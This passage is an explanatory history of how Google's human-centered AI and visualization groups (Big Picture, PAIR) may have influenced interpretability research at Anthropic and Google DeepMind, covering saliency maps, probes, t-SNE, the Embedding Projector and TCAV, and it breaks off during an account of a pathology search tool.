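# How human-centered AI and design research groups shaped interpretability research in industry

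## The groups, the methods and what would count as influence

Interpretability is research on why a machine learning model behaves as it does, including what happens inside it. It is needed because programmers write only the procedure that trains a model. That procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that the model's behavior depends on, and nobody can explain that behavior just by reading the numbers. Researchers who have tried to explain it came from machine learning, the study of language, data visualization, design and human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers.

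From the mid-2010s, Google, Microsoft and IBM employed designers and human-computer interaction researchers to make models understandable. Much of the best-known work on the internals of models now comes from teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose stated purpose is safety. The work of the earlier and later groups is similar in places, as both look for recognizable human ideas among a network's internal numbers and present what they find in interactive diagrams. It is hard to tell whether the earlier groups influenced the later ones, because people who study the same object often arrive at similar ideas independently.

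### A classifier for handwritten digits

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a common beginner's example, a network reads handwritten digits from images 28 pixels wide and 28 high. In *Data visualization and designing AI*, a talk to data analysts, Viégas and Wattenberg (2021) explain how to turn such an image into numbers the network can process. Each pixel gets a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the values are written in a row to make a list of 784 numbers.

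Suppose the network passes this list to a layer of 100 units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every pixel value by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The output a is the unit's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of 100 outputs. Further layers do similar arithmetic on the activations, and the last layer produces ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. No person chooses the weights, of which the first layer alone has 78,400. They start out random, and during training a program runs thousands of labelled images through the network and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights so that the score of the correct digit rises.

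A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something. In the digit classifier, one unit might have a high activation whenever the top half of the image contains a closed loop, and another whenever the bottom half does. If both feed into the score for 8 with large positive weights, the two features and their connections form a circuit, which is a group of connected parts that carry out a recognizable computation. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation in this way. The term also refers to the community that grew around that aim.

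Real networks are messier than this. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article, shows that the image classifier GoogLeNet has several units that respond to a labrador's floppy ears, and these seem to differ in how droopy an ear they respond to. A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features in weighted combinations of many units, which they picture as directions in a space with one dimension per unit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for, so that raising or suppressing it should change the model's behavior to match.

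Suppose the classifier mistakes a 3 for an 8. A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of the input most affected the output. One common method calculates how quickly the score for 8 would change if each of the 784 pixels became slightly brighter, and draws the results as a 28-by-28 image. Strong marks at the two gaps on the left of the 3 would suggest that stray ink there caused the mistake. But the map contains no information about loops. As Barez and colleagues point out, such a map can highlight the influential regions of an image without revealing how the model represents them or uses them from layer to layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds that a single pixel means little by itself, and that the usual map covers only one possible answer at a time.

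A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information, such as the slant of a digit. When Viégas and Wattenberg plotted the digit images so that similar ones sat close together, the 1s that leaned left gathered on one side of their cluster and the 1s that leaned right on the other. To test whether the digit classifier's activations still contain information about slant, a researcher could label a thousand 1s as leaning left or right, record the 100 activations each one produces, and fit a simple statistical model that predicts slant from those activations. If the model also predicts slant well for new images, the activations contain that information.

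That finding doesn't show that the network uses slant. The information was already in the pixels, and some of it may simply have remained through the network's computations. To learn whether slant matters, the researcher has to alter the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the network's answers change.

### What designers were doing in AI companies

Human-computer interaction researchers interview people about their work, watch them do it, build trial interfaces and measure whether they help. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that people come to understand language models through dialogue with them. It lists the parts of human-computer interaction that bear on interpretability, including interfaces for presenting explanations, systems in which people help train a model, and research on how people and AI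 work together. It also notes that human biases and limited attention are at least as much of a problem as they were before language models.

Those limits matter even to someone who cares only about the network. A complete list of activations accurately records what a network computed on one image, but it is useless to a reader. GoogLeNet has tens of thousands of neurons, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* judges too much information to show anyone. Somebody has to decide how to group them, and the article treats that as an interface design decision.

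Google's researchers also gave more practical reasons for the work. According to Viégas and Wattenberg, software engineers with a misbehaving model tend to debug their program first, when the fault may lie in data they have never looked at. Their example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that thousands of people have used to test image classifiers. Viégas and Wattenberg sorted the photographs by how certain a classifier was of each label and looked at those labeled "cat" that it had rated as almost certainly not cats. One was a frog that a person had mislabeled, so the classifier's rating was correct.

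Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, say that research on AI should serve the engineers who build it, experts such as doctors and farmers who might work with it, and everyday users. They suggest treating AI as "a material to design with". Google's *The UX of AI* describes a parallel effort among the company's product designers to keep machine learning grounded in human needs. These accounts come from people who already had jobs doing this work, so they are good evidence of how those people justified it, but only indirect evidence of why managers were willing to pay for it.

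### The groups

In this report, a human-centered group is a research team whose work starts with the people who build, use or are affected by AI. Google's Big Picture group was a team of visualization researchers within Google Brain, the company's deep learning division. Its projects, listed on Google's *Big Picture Group* page, range from SmoothGrad, a technique for improving saliency maps, to a timeline of musical genres. The group later became part of PAIR (People + AI Research), which Google launched in July 2017. Google describes PAIR as a multidisciplinary team that does fundamental research, builds tools and creates design frameworks, and that believes machine learning should involve the communities it affects.

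Human-computer interaction researchers at Microsoft Research and IBM Research studied what people do with explanations of a model.

The Distill authors are harder to classify. Distill was an online journal of interactive articles about machine learning, and several of its main contributors worked at Google Brain. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in Distill, argued that machine learning researchers had developed powerful methods but neglected interfaces, while human-computer interaction researchers had begun to build rich interfaces but had not engaged deeply with the methods.

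Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both develop large AI models, have what can be called safety teams, meaning teams whose stated purpose is to prevent harmful or uncontrolled behavior by AI models. Anthropic says its interpretability team studies how large language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety". Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training program, the team aims to use the internals of models to understand them and make them safer, for example by detecting deception.

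### Evidence of influence

One group influenced another if the second group's questions, methods or presentation would have been different without the first. Nobody can test this directly, but there are four kinds of indirect evidence: shared authors and careers, citation and the reuse of methods, stated research agendas, and the reuse of formats and tools.

Careers are the easiest to trace. Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, as Viégas and Wattenberg did, and became the research lead of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team's job advertisement, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, lists the Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* among the earlier work by its members on which its research builds. That establishes the link from Distill to Anthropic about as firmly as evidence of this kind can, but leaves open whether the Distill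 work owed anything to Google's human-centered groups. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), who introduced the article in a blog post of the same title, trace it to attempts in 2015 to visualize how networks understand images, which also led to DeepDream, a program known for its psychedelic pictures. Working for the same employer gives people the opportunity to influence each other, but doesn't show that they did.

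Citations have the advantage of being countable. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes an analysis of explainable AI research that mapped 289 core papers and 12,412 papers citing them. Such a map can show which communities read each other's work. But authors cite for many reasons, including courtesy and disagreement, so a citation does not show that the later work depended on the earlier.

A missing citation is also hard to interpret. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the rift between mechanistic interpretability and older research on language models, reports that until mid-2023 most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. A count restricted to academic papers would miss nearly all of that work.

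Reuse of a method is better evidence of influence than a citation, because someone who runs another group's algorithm or code depends on that part of the group's work. But a reused method can still be misattributed. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide by Nanda attributed it to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

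A group's stated agenda is the best source for which questions it thought worth asking. The 2017 announcement of PAIR mentions inclusion, education and new applications, while the Anthropic advertisement describes mechanistic understanding as "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". Nothing in these two documents suggests that one group shaped the other. But both are public statements meant to attract readers or recruits, and people can't always say where their questions came from, so the lack of an acknowledgment is weak evidence that there was no influence. An explicit acknowledgment is much stronger evidence of influence, particularly if it dates from the time of the work rather than years later.

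The influence of a format or tool can be documented directly. After Viégas and Wattenberg published an interactive simulation of a bank deciding on loans, a criminal justice department in the United States wrote to ask whether they could make something similar for its own decisions. Influence is usually harder to establish, because interactive diagrams are common on the web and anyone can build one. A safety team might also borrow the look of an interactive article without adopting its authors' views about who ought to understand AI.

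### Independent discovery

The main rival explanation is that the groups arrived at similar methods independently. Everyone who worked on neural networks faced the same opaque models, and there were few obvious methods to try, such as finding the inputs that most activate a unit, identifying which pixels mattered to the output, or checking whether the activations contain some known piece of information.

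Two other communities arrived at similar methods with little contact. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts that natural language processing researchers who studied language models were at first mostly unaware of mechanistic work, and later criticized it for "rediscovering" methods they already had. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the two communities' methods and goals so similar that they sort papers by the lead authors' networks and backgrounds instead. A likeness between a PAIR project and an Anthropic paper is therefore weak evidence of influence.

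Two groups' work may also be similar because both drew on the same earlier research. The idea that a direction in a space of numbers can carry meaning was already familiar from word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in such a space. Viégas and Wattenberg show a figure from a famous early paper in which one direction corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital. Human-centered researchers and safety researchers could both have taken the idea from word embeddings. Safety teams have extracted millions of features from language models using a technique that Barez and colleagues trace back to 1990s research on sparse coding, which long predates all of these groups.

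The rival explanation also has limits. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* measures how much each of a network's detectors contributed to an answer, and it calls similar work by Been Kim and colleagues "contemporaneous". The term implies that neither followed the other, but it doesn't rule out influence, because Kim also worked at Google, and people at one company can exchange early ideas for months before either side publishes.

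Independent discovery is most plausible when anyone working on the problem would have to take the same step. It explains much less well why two groups would share an arbitrary choice, such as an unusual name, a particular layout or a piece of software. A single piece of work can also involve both independent discovery and influence, if researchers found the method themselves but learned from designers how to present it.

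## Visualization designers join Google's deep learning researchers, 2014–2017

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg were known for public data visualization long before working on neural networks. Wattenberg, who has a doctorate in mathematics, led development of the Map of the Market, a popular visualization on the financial site SmartMoney.com. Viégas trained as a graphic designer, then studied at the MIT Media Lab. The computing magazine ACM Queue credits her pictures of people's chat histories and e-mail archives with showing that a visualization can express emotion as well as present data. At IBM, they created *Many Eyes*, a free website where anyone could upload a data set, visualize it and discuss the result.

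In April 2010 the visualization blog FlowingData (2010) announced that Viégas and her business partner had left IBM and founded Flowing Media, a consultancy aimed at "consumers and mass audiences". Viégas, quoted in Reeve's *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*, says that when Google called, the pair thought they had their first big client, but the callers explained that Google wanted to hire them.

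At Google they first made visualizations with many teams. By 2012 they led a data visualization group in Google's Cambridge, Massachusetts, office, whose work included a display of how posts spread through the company's social network. Wattenberg told a meeting of computer science faculty that a visualization could show "the full detail of the data" if the designer handled the complexity well (Johnson, 2012, *Big Pictures with Big Messages*).

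The move to machine learning was gradual. Google's list of the group's publications includes a paper on predicting ad clicks, which Wattenberg wrote with the machine learning researcher D. Sculley and others. Viégas and Wattenberg were also among the dozens of people who wrote the 2015 paper on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Viégas told Reeve, apparently in 2018, that they had joined Google Brain about two and a half years earlier, which puts the move around the end of 2015. Their talk titles also changed, from a 2013 keynote called "Visualization for Everyone" to one in April 2016 called "Seeing Machines Think". Google's page for their team, the Big Picture group, gives its focus as "ways to illuminate the data and algorithms used in machine intelligence".

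### TensorFlow Playground

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that anyone can train in a web browser. The team built it to help beginners, who find the equations hard to picture and lack the intuition that experts use for many decisions, such as how many layers a network should have. Experts acquire that intuition by coding and training many networks, and the Playground lets beginners acquire some of it faster.

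Each input is a point in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The task might be to separate a cluster of points at the center from a ring of points around it. The user picks the number of layers and units, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and several other settings, then presses "play". Each unit's box contains a heatmap, a small square whose colors show the unit's activation for every possible input. A first-layer unit that receives only x₁ and x₂ can only divide the square along a straight line. Later units combine several of these divisions, and as training continues, a closed patch forms over the center of the final heatmap.

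Failures are also visible. If the network is larger than the task requires, the heatmaps may show that a few units in the first hidden layer have already nearly solved the problem, while many others hardly affect the answer. If the learning rate is far too high, the heatmaps become harshly contrasted and the lines for the weights thicken.

The Playground can show each unit's full response because its networks have only two inputs. The digit classifier has 784, so a unit's response to every possible image can't be drawn. Smilkov and colleagues designed the Playground for students, and suggested only in their closing paragraph that small "research playgrounds" might help researchers too. It did very well as a teaching tool. *GAN Lab* (2018) reports that Google added it to the machine learning course for its employees, and *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, calls it a "go-to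 tool" for gaining intuition. *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) is openly modeled on it.

Smilkov and colleagues write that they took inspiration for the Playground from Chris Olah's interactive essays on neural networks and from browser demonstrations by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. In this case, the documented influence runs from Olah, who later worked at Anthropic, to Google's visualization designers.

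### The Embedding Projector and the translation picture

Larger networks need a different kind of picture because many of them represent words, songs or images as embeddings, which are points in a space of hundreds of dimensions. For *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) asked engineers and researchers at Google what they wanted to learn from these points. Many wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbors. For example, an engineer who had made an embedding of songs might check that "Stairway to Heaven" was close to "Whole Lotta Love" and not to "Let It Go" from *Frozen*. Others wanted to see large clusters and the overall shape, or to find meaningful directions.

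The Embedding Projector draws the points in two or three dimensions by any of three methods. Principal component analysis works rather like casting a shadow, from the angle at which the points look most spread out. A method called t-SNE arranges the points afresh, trying to keep close neighbors together and allowing larger distances to change. With the third method, users define an axis themselves. They type two searches, and the program averages the points that match each search and subtracts one average from the other:

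axis = average of points matching search A − average of points matching search B

A point's position along the axis shows which of the two groups it resembles more. When Smilkov and colleagues tried this on short e-mail replies, they found a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in periods and those ending in exclamation points. They knew of no other tool that helped people find such directions. Wattenberg later co-wrote the paper on concept activation vectors, which also use a person's examples to define a direction in a network's activations.

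On his web page *Machine Learning*, Wattenberg describes the Projector as "a kind of scientific instrument" and gives a study of machine translation as an example. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster et al., 2016) describes single networks trained to translate between several languages. One was trained only on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples, yet it could translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish. It scored 21.6 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, compared with 31.5 for a network trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs. The network's ability to translate between a pair it had not been trained on raised the question of whether such networks represent a sentence's meaning in the same way regardless of language.

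Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences, each available in English, Japanese and Korean. A network trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean examples translated each version into the other two languages, producing 444 translations. At every step of a translation, the network computes a list of numbers that summarizes the parts of the source sentence relevant to that step. The researchers plotted all 9,978 lists in the Embedding Projector using t-SNE and gave each of the 74 sentences its own color.

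The points formed clear clusters, each of a single color. One cluster consisted of translations of "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude." Some of this clustering is unsurprising, since two translations of the same English sentence start from the same words. But when the researchers recolored the cluster by source language, they found that it included English, Japanese and Korean. They took this as evidence of an interlingua, a representation of meaning that the languages share.

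### How projections mislead

The picture relied on t-SNE. That same autumn, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) published *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a guide to the algorithm's dangers. They ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they already knew, including 500 random points in 100 dimensions that contained no groups. The algorithm has a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbors each point has. At a perplexity of 2, the random points appeared to form dramatic clusters. A researcher who tried several settings and kept the most striking picture would have found groups that weren't in the data.

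Cluster sizes and the distances between clusters are unreliable too. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size, because t-SNE measures distance relative to how crowded each region is. In another test, with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another pair. A perplexity of 50 showed the gaps well when each cluster had 50 points, but no perplexity tested did so when each had 200. So an engineer who sees a wide gap between ballads and heavy metal in a t-SNE map of songs can't conclude that the embedding puts them far apart.

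The stratosphere cluster holds up fairly well against these warnings. The algorithm could have made clumps out of noise, but it had no access to the colors, so those clumps would not have matched the sentences. Like a probe, the picture can't show that the network uses the information in those lists of numbers, and the researchers did not alter the numbers to find out.

In another of their networks, however, many direct Portuguese-to-Spanish translations lay in a large region apart from the rest. That gap alone might have been an artifact of t-SNE, but Johnson and colleagues also measured distances in the original 1,024 dimensions, which t-SNE does not affect. Translations tended to be worse the further they lay from the same sentence's translation in a language pair the network had trained on. The correlation was −0.42, so distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in quality.

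Claims about the picture varied in strength. The 2016 paper concludes that visual interpretation "shows" a form of interlingua, while the abstract of the journal version, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2017), says only that the analyses hint at one. Others made much stronger claims. MultiLingual's *Why zero-shot translation may be the most important MT development in localization* recalls the hyperbole of the time, including the claim that Google's system "had invented its own language".

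The t-SNE article influenced at least one later tool. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) uses principal component analysis by default because, it says, citing the article, this method "highlights, rather than distorts" the overall structure. Its prospective users also wanted to get the same picture every time. The t-SNE article appeared in Distill, and its acknowledgments thank Olah and Shan Carter for creating the platform and Carter for design and editorial help. Carter was also a co-author of the Playground paper, so Olah's circle and the Big Picture group were working together by late 2016. The documented help concerned publishing and presentation, though, and does not show whether either side changed what the other chose to study.

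### PAIR's first agenda

Google launched PAIR on July 10, 2017. Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI* names Viégas, Wattenberg and Jess Holbrook, a user experience researcher, as its founders. In the launch announcement, Wattenberg and Viégas posed questions about the group's three audiences. They asked how to make machine learning systems easier for engineers and researchers to build and understand, and how AI could support the work of experts in other fields. For everyday users, they asked how to make machine learning inclusive and whether design thinking could lead to entirely new applications.

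Their description of AI as "a material to design with" relates to that last question. They compared AI to computer graphics, where technical advances had led to new kinds of interfaces as well as better pictures. Holbrook later described a practical way to apply the idea in a talk reported in Current Berkman People and Projects' *[liveblog][PAIR] Jess Holbrook* (2017). Developers usually find a data set and then look for a problem it could solve, but Holbrook wanted them to start with a problem, such as diagnosing plant diseases, and then look for suitable data. Vanian (2017), in *This Is How Google Wants to ‘Humanize’ Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the announcement did not explain exactly how PAIR would help professionals.

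The word "interpretability" does not appear in the announcement. The closest reference is the question about helping engineers understand their systems. Wattenberg and Viégas used the phrase "opacity and confusion" about training data. Facets, a pair of tools released that day, was meant to make that data visible.

Interpretability became an explicit theme two months later, at PAIR's first symposium on September 26, 2017. Google (2017) listed the topics as model interpretability, augmented intelligence, inclusivity and human–AI collaboration. Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Google AI Conference* (2017) estimated that about 100 people attended, perhaps half of them from Google. John Giannandrea, the vice president in charge of AI and search, used the translation clusters as an example of interpretability. He also showed a saliency map indicating that a network had recognized a fireboat by its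 jets of water. "We need to invest in tools to understand the models," he said. He then discussed controllability, by which he meant things like more inclusive training data and constraints that developers build into a model.

Neither the launch announcement nor Google's description of the symposium mentions AI safety, and none of the ten talk titles on Google's list includes the word "safety". At least one speaker criticized safety researchers' concerns. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][pair] Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the source of bias* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, who worked at Google, likened the anxiety in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines more capable than people, to earlier moral panics. He argued that AI systems already have human values, because they learn from human data, and that those values are the problem. The blogger warned that these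 were hasty paraphrases, so the details may be off.

PAIR's founders did not publicly give safety as a reason for starting the group, although others were already connecting it with interpretability in 2017. That year's symposium on interpretability at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included "safe AI" in a long list of fields that interpretability could affect, according to NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Two short documents are not enough to conclude that the founders were indifferent to safety, and Wattenberg's web page connects interpretability and controllability with "many contemporary concerns about AI".

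PAIR wanted interpretability to give practical help to particular people, above all engineers who needed to find faults in their models and data. Much of that help doesn't require reverse-engineering a network. Some research presented at the symposium did examine the inner workings of networks. According to Joho the Blog, computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba described a network that had been trained to recognize places, and some of its units had learned to detect lamps, cars or roads. His team could
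 put names to more than half of the units, the blog reports. Torralba presented this as a way to understand what networks learn and perhaps to train them with fewer labels. PAIR's announcement did not include the goal of explaining a network unit by unit, and it did not discuss how to check a model for harmful behavior that its builders had not thought to test for.

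## Explanations tested on people and built from human concepts, 2017–2019

In February 2017, five months before PAIR's launch, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they can't state completely what they want from a system. Safety was one of their five examples, because nobody can list and test every situation in which a complex system might fail. Ethics was another, since a lender may want a fair loan classifier without being able to write down everything fairness requires. In such cases, a person can at least inspect the system's reasoning. By June of that year, Been Kim was working at Google with Viégas and Wattenberg, so someone close to PAIR had linked interpretability to safety before the group existed.

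They counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in five years, and their main complaint was that most evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a type of model, such as a short list of rules, interpretable and then compete to build the most accurate model of that type.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task. For example, researchers might measure whether doctors catch more errors when they diagnose patients with a model's explanations than without them. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need no special training do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for the quality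 of the explanation. This is the cheapest level, but it makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that the first level was already normal practice in human-computer interaction and visualization. They said only that their reasoning "aligns with" those fields' methods, not that it came from them, but they held up both fields as a model for machine learning researchers.

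### Saliency maps and the sanity checks

Kim's next paper with Viégas and Wattenberg, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), did not meet this standard. The team wanted to make saliency maps easier to read. The usual map is based on the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each pixel. For a photograph of a gazelle, this map picks out the animal only roughly and is full of bright specks. The team suspected that the specks came from instability in the gradient rather than from pixels the network relies on, because a change to the image too slight for a person to see could alter a pixel's gradient sharply even though the network still classified the image correctly.

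Their remedy was to make many copies of the image, add different random noise to each one, and average the maps:

M̂(x) = [M(x + g₁) + M(x + g₂) + … + M(x + gₙ)] / n

Here M(x) is the ordinary map for image x, and each g is a new sample of noise drawn from a bell curve. Specks that appear in only a few of the maps fade, and marks that appear in most of them remain. The best maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

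The paper also gives practical advice on displaying the maps. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map may look black unless the designer caps the extreme values. Some methods multiply the map by the image, which sharpens the picture, but if black has the value 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and found that SmoothGrad's highlights fell on the object more consistently than those of the plain gradient. They acknowledged that nobody knew how to score a map numerically, because nobody knew what the correct map was. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputed their account of why the method works, arguing that it adds higher-order derivatives to the map and does not smooth the gradient. This objection seems partly about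 wording, since averaging over such noise is a form of smoothing, however one expands the result. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses the same averaging, with about 50 copies.

A saliency map can look clean and still be wrong about the network. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights in the top layer of a trained image classifier with random numbers, then did the same to each layer below in turn until no trained weights remained. At each step they redrew the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. A network with random weights can't recognize a junco, so a map that depends on what the network has learned should change completely.

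Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, hardly changed. With two other methods, the bird's outline remained visible after several layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorize them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten 0, while SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially.

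The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues used a one-layer network to show why. A pixel's gradient in such a network depends on which nearby units are active. Across an evenly colored area the same units are active, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, so a line appears whatever the weights are. Giannandrea showed a saliency map of a fireboat at PAIR's 2017 symposium, and the audience couldn't have told by looking at it whether it was accurate.

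Members of the human-centered group helped with this criticism. Kim was a co-author, and the acknowledgments thank PAIR for its open-source code and Wattenberg for critical feedback. Other researchers later used skepticism about saliency maps to justify a new research program. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. Researchers still use the original test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check its own maps.

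### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Even an accurate saliency map covers only one picture and marks only locations in it. If the ears are bright in one map of a cat and dim in another, it is hard to say how much ears matter to the class "cat". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that gives a number for how much a concept matters to a class. It works on an already trained network and is meant for people with little or no expertise in machine learning, who can test any concept they can illustrate with examples.

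Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs them through the network, and records the activations in one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the striped examples.

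So far this is an ordinary probe. TCAV also tests whether the network's answer depends on what the probe has found. For each zebra photograph x, the program calculates how fast the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved a tiny distance in the direction v:

S(x) = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations) · v

The dot means that each number in the gradient is multiplied by the matching number in v, and the products are added up. This is called a directional derivative. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive:

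TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

In a hypothetical layer with only two units, the striped pictures have average activations of (4, 5) and the random pictures (1, 1). One simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between these averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the concept vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). The analyst then tests four photographs of zebras.

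| Photograph | Gradient of zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| C | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |
| D | (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.3 + 0.32 = 0.02 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph D counts as much as A, although stripes hardly affect D's score. Kim and colleagues noted that TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity and that other measures could include its size. A high TCAV score therefore means that a concept pushes most pictures toward the class, though possibly only very slightly.

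Any set of pictures will produce a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and uses a t-test to check whether the average score differs reliably from 0.5. If four runs gave 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, the scores would at least consistently indicate that stripes help. If they gave 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, the average would be 0.5 and the analyst should discard the result. In one layer of a real network, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the result failed the test and was discarded.

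The zebra example uses the same subtraction of averages as the custom axis in the Embedding Projector. Kim and colleagues thank Daniel Smilkov, who led the work on the Projector, for helpful discussions, but they say their motivation came from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had trained linear classifiers to detect concepts that were not among a network's own labels. They also thank Olah for code, and "Christopher", evidently also Olah, for sharing early work on tracing a network's answers to meaningful channels (sets of units that detect the same thing in different parts of an image). These acknowledgments show that Kim's team had seen some of Olah's work before finishing their own, but not how much it changed TCAV.

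### TCAV compared with a known answer

When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, many of the results matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. For dumbbells, the most important of the concepts tested was arms, which the team had defined with just 30 pictures from a search engine. Other results were less welcome. For example, the concept "female" was relevant to the class "apron", even though nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender.

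Saliency maps had misled people by looking plausible, and these results were plausible too, so the team built a test case with a known answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one set every caption was correct, and in the others some or all were replaced with random words. They trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions, then tested each network on pictures without captions. A network would do well on this test only if it had learned to rely on the pictures rather than the captions.

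All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely.

The team then showed saliency maps from two of these networks to 50 people recruited online. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of map, one of which was SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. The maps correctly conveyed which was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

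Three of SmoothGrad's five authors published evidence that people could not use its maps for this purpose. The study was what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a human-grounded evaluation, which tests ordinary people on a simplified task. But the comparison with TCAV is uneven, because nobody in the study saw a TCAV score. TCAV recovered the right answer and people did not recover it from saliency maps, but the experiment did not test whether people would have understood the network better with TCAV.

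In a medical example closer to a real application, a network graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for that grade and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, which was consistent with a known fault: the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. TCAV gave her no way to do so, and her comment was anecdotal evidence rather than the result of an experiment with users.

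### Concepts as controls for pathologists

Two years later, some of the same researchers gave doctors controls based on concept vectors, for an image search rather than a diagnosis. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, an experimental Google search tool that takes a pathologist's image of tissue and finds similar images from past patients, along with their diagnoses. Kim, Smilkov, Wattenberg and Viégas were among the co-authors.

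The project began with interviews and paper prototypes, and three pathologists met with the team about every two weeks over several months. They said that no single measure of similarity would be enough. A pathologist might want the search to focus on the glands in an image and ignore inflammation, then want it to focus on the inflammation a few minutes later.

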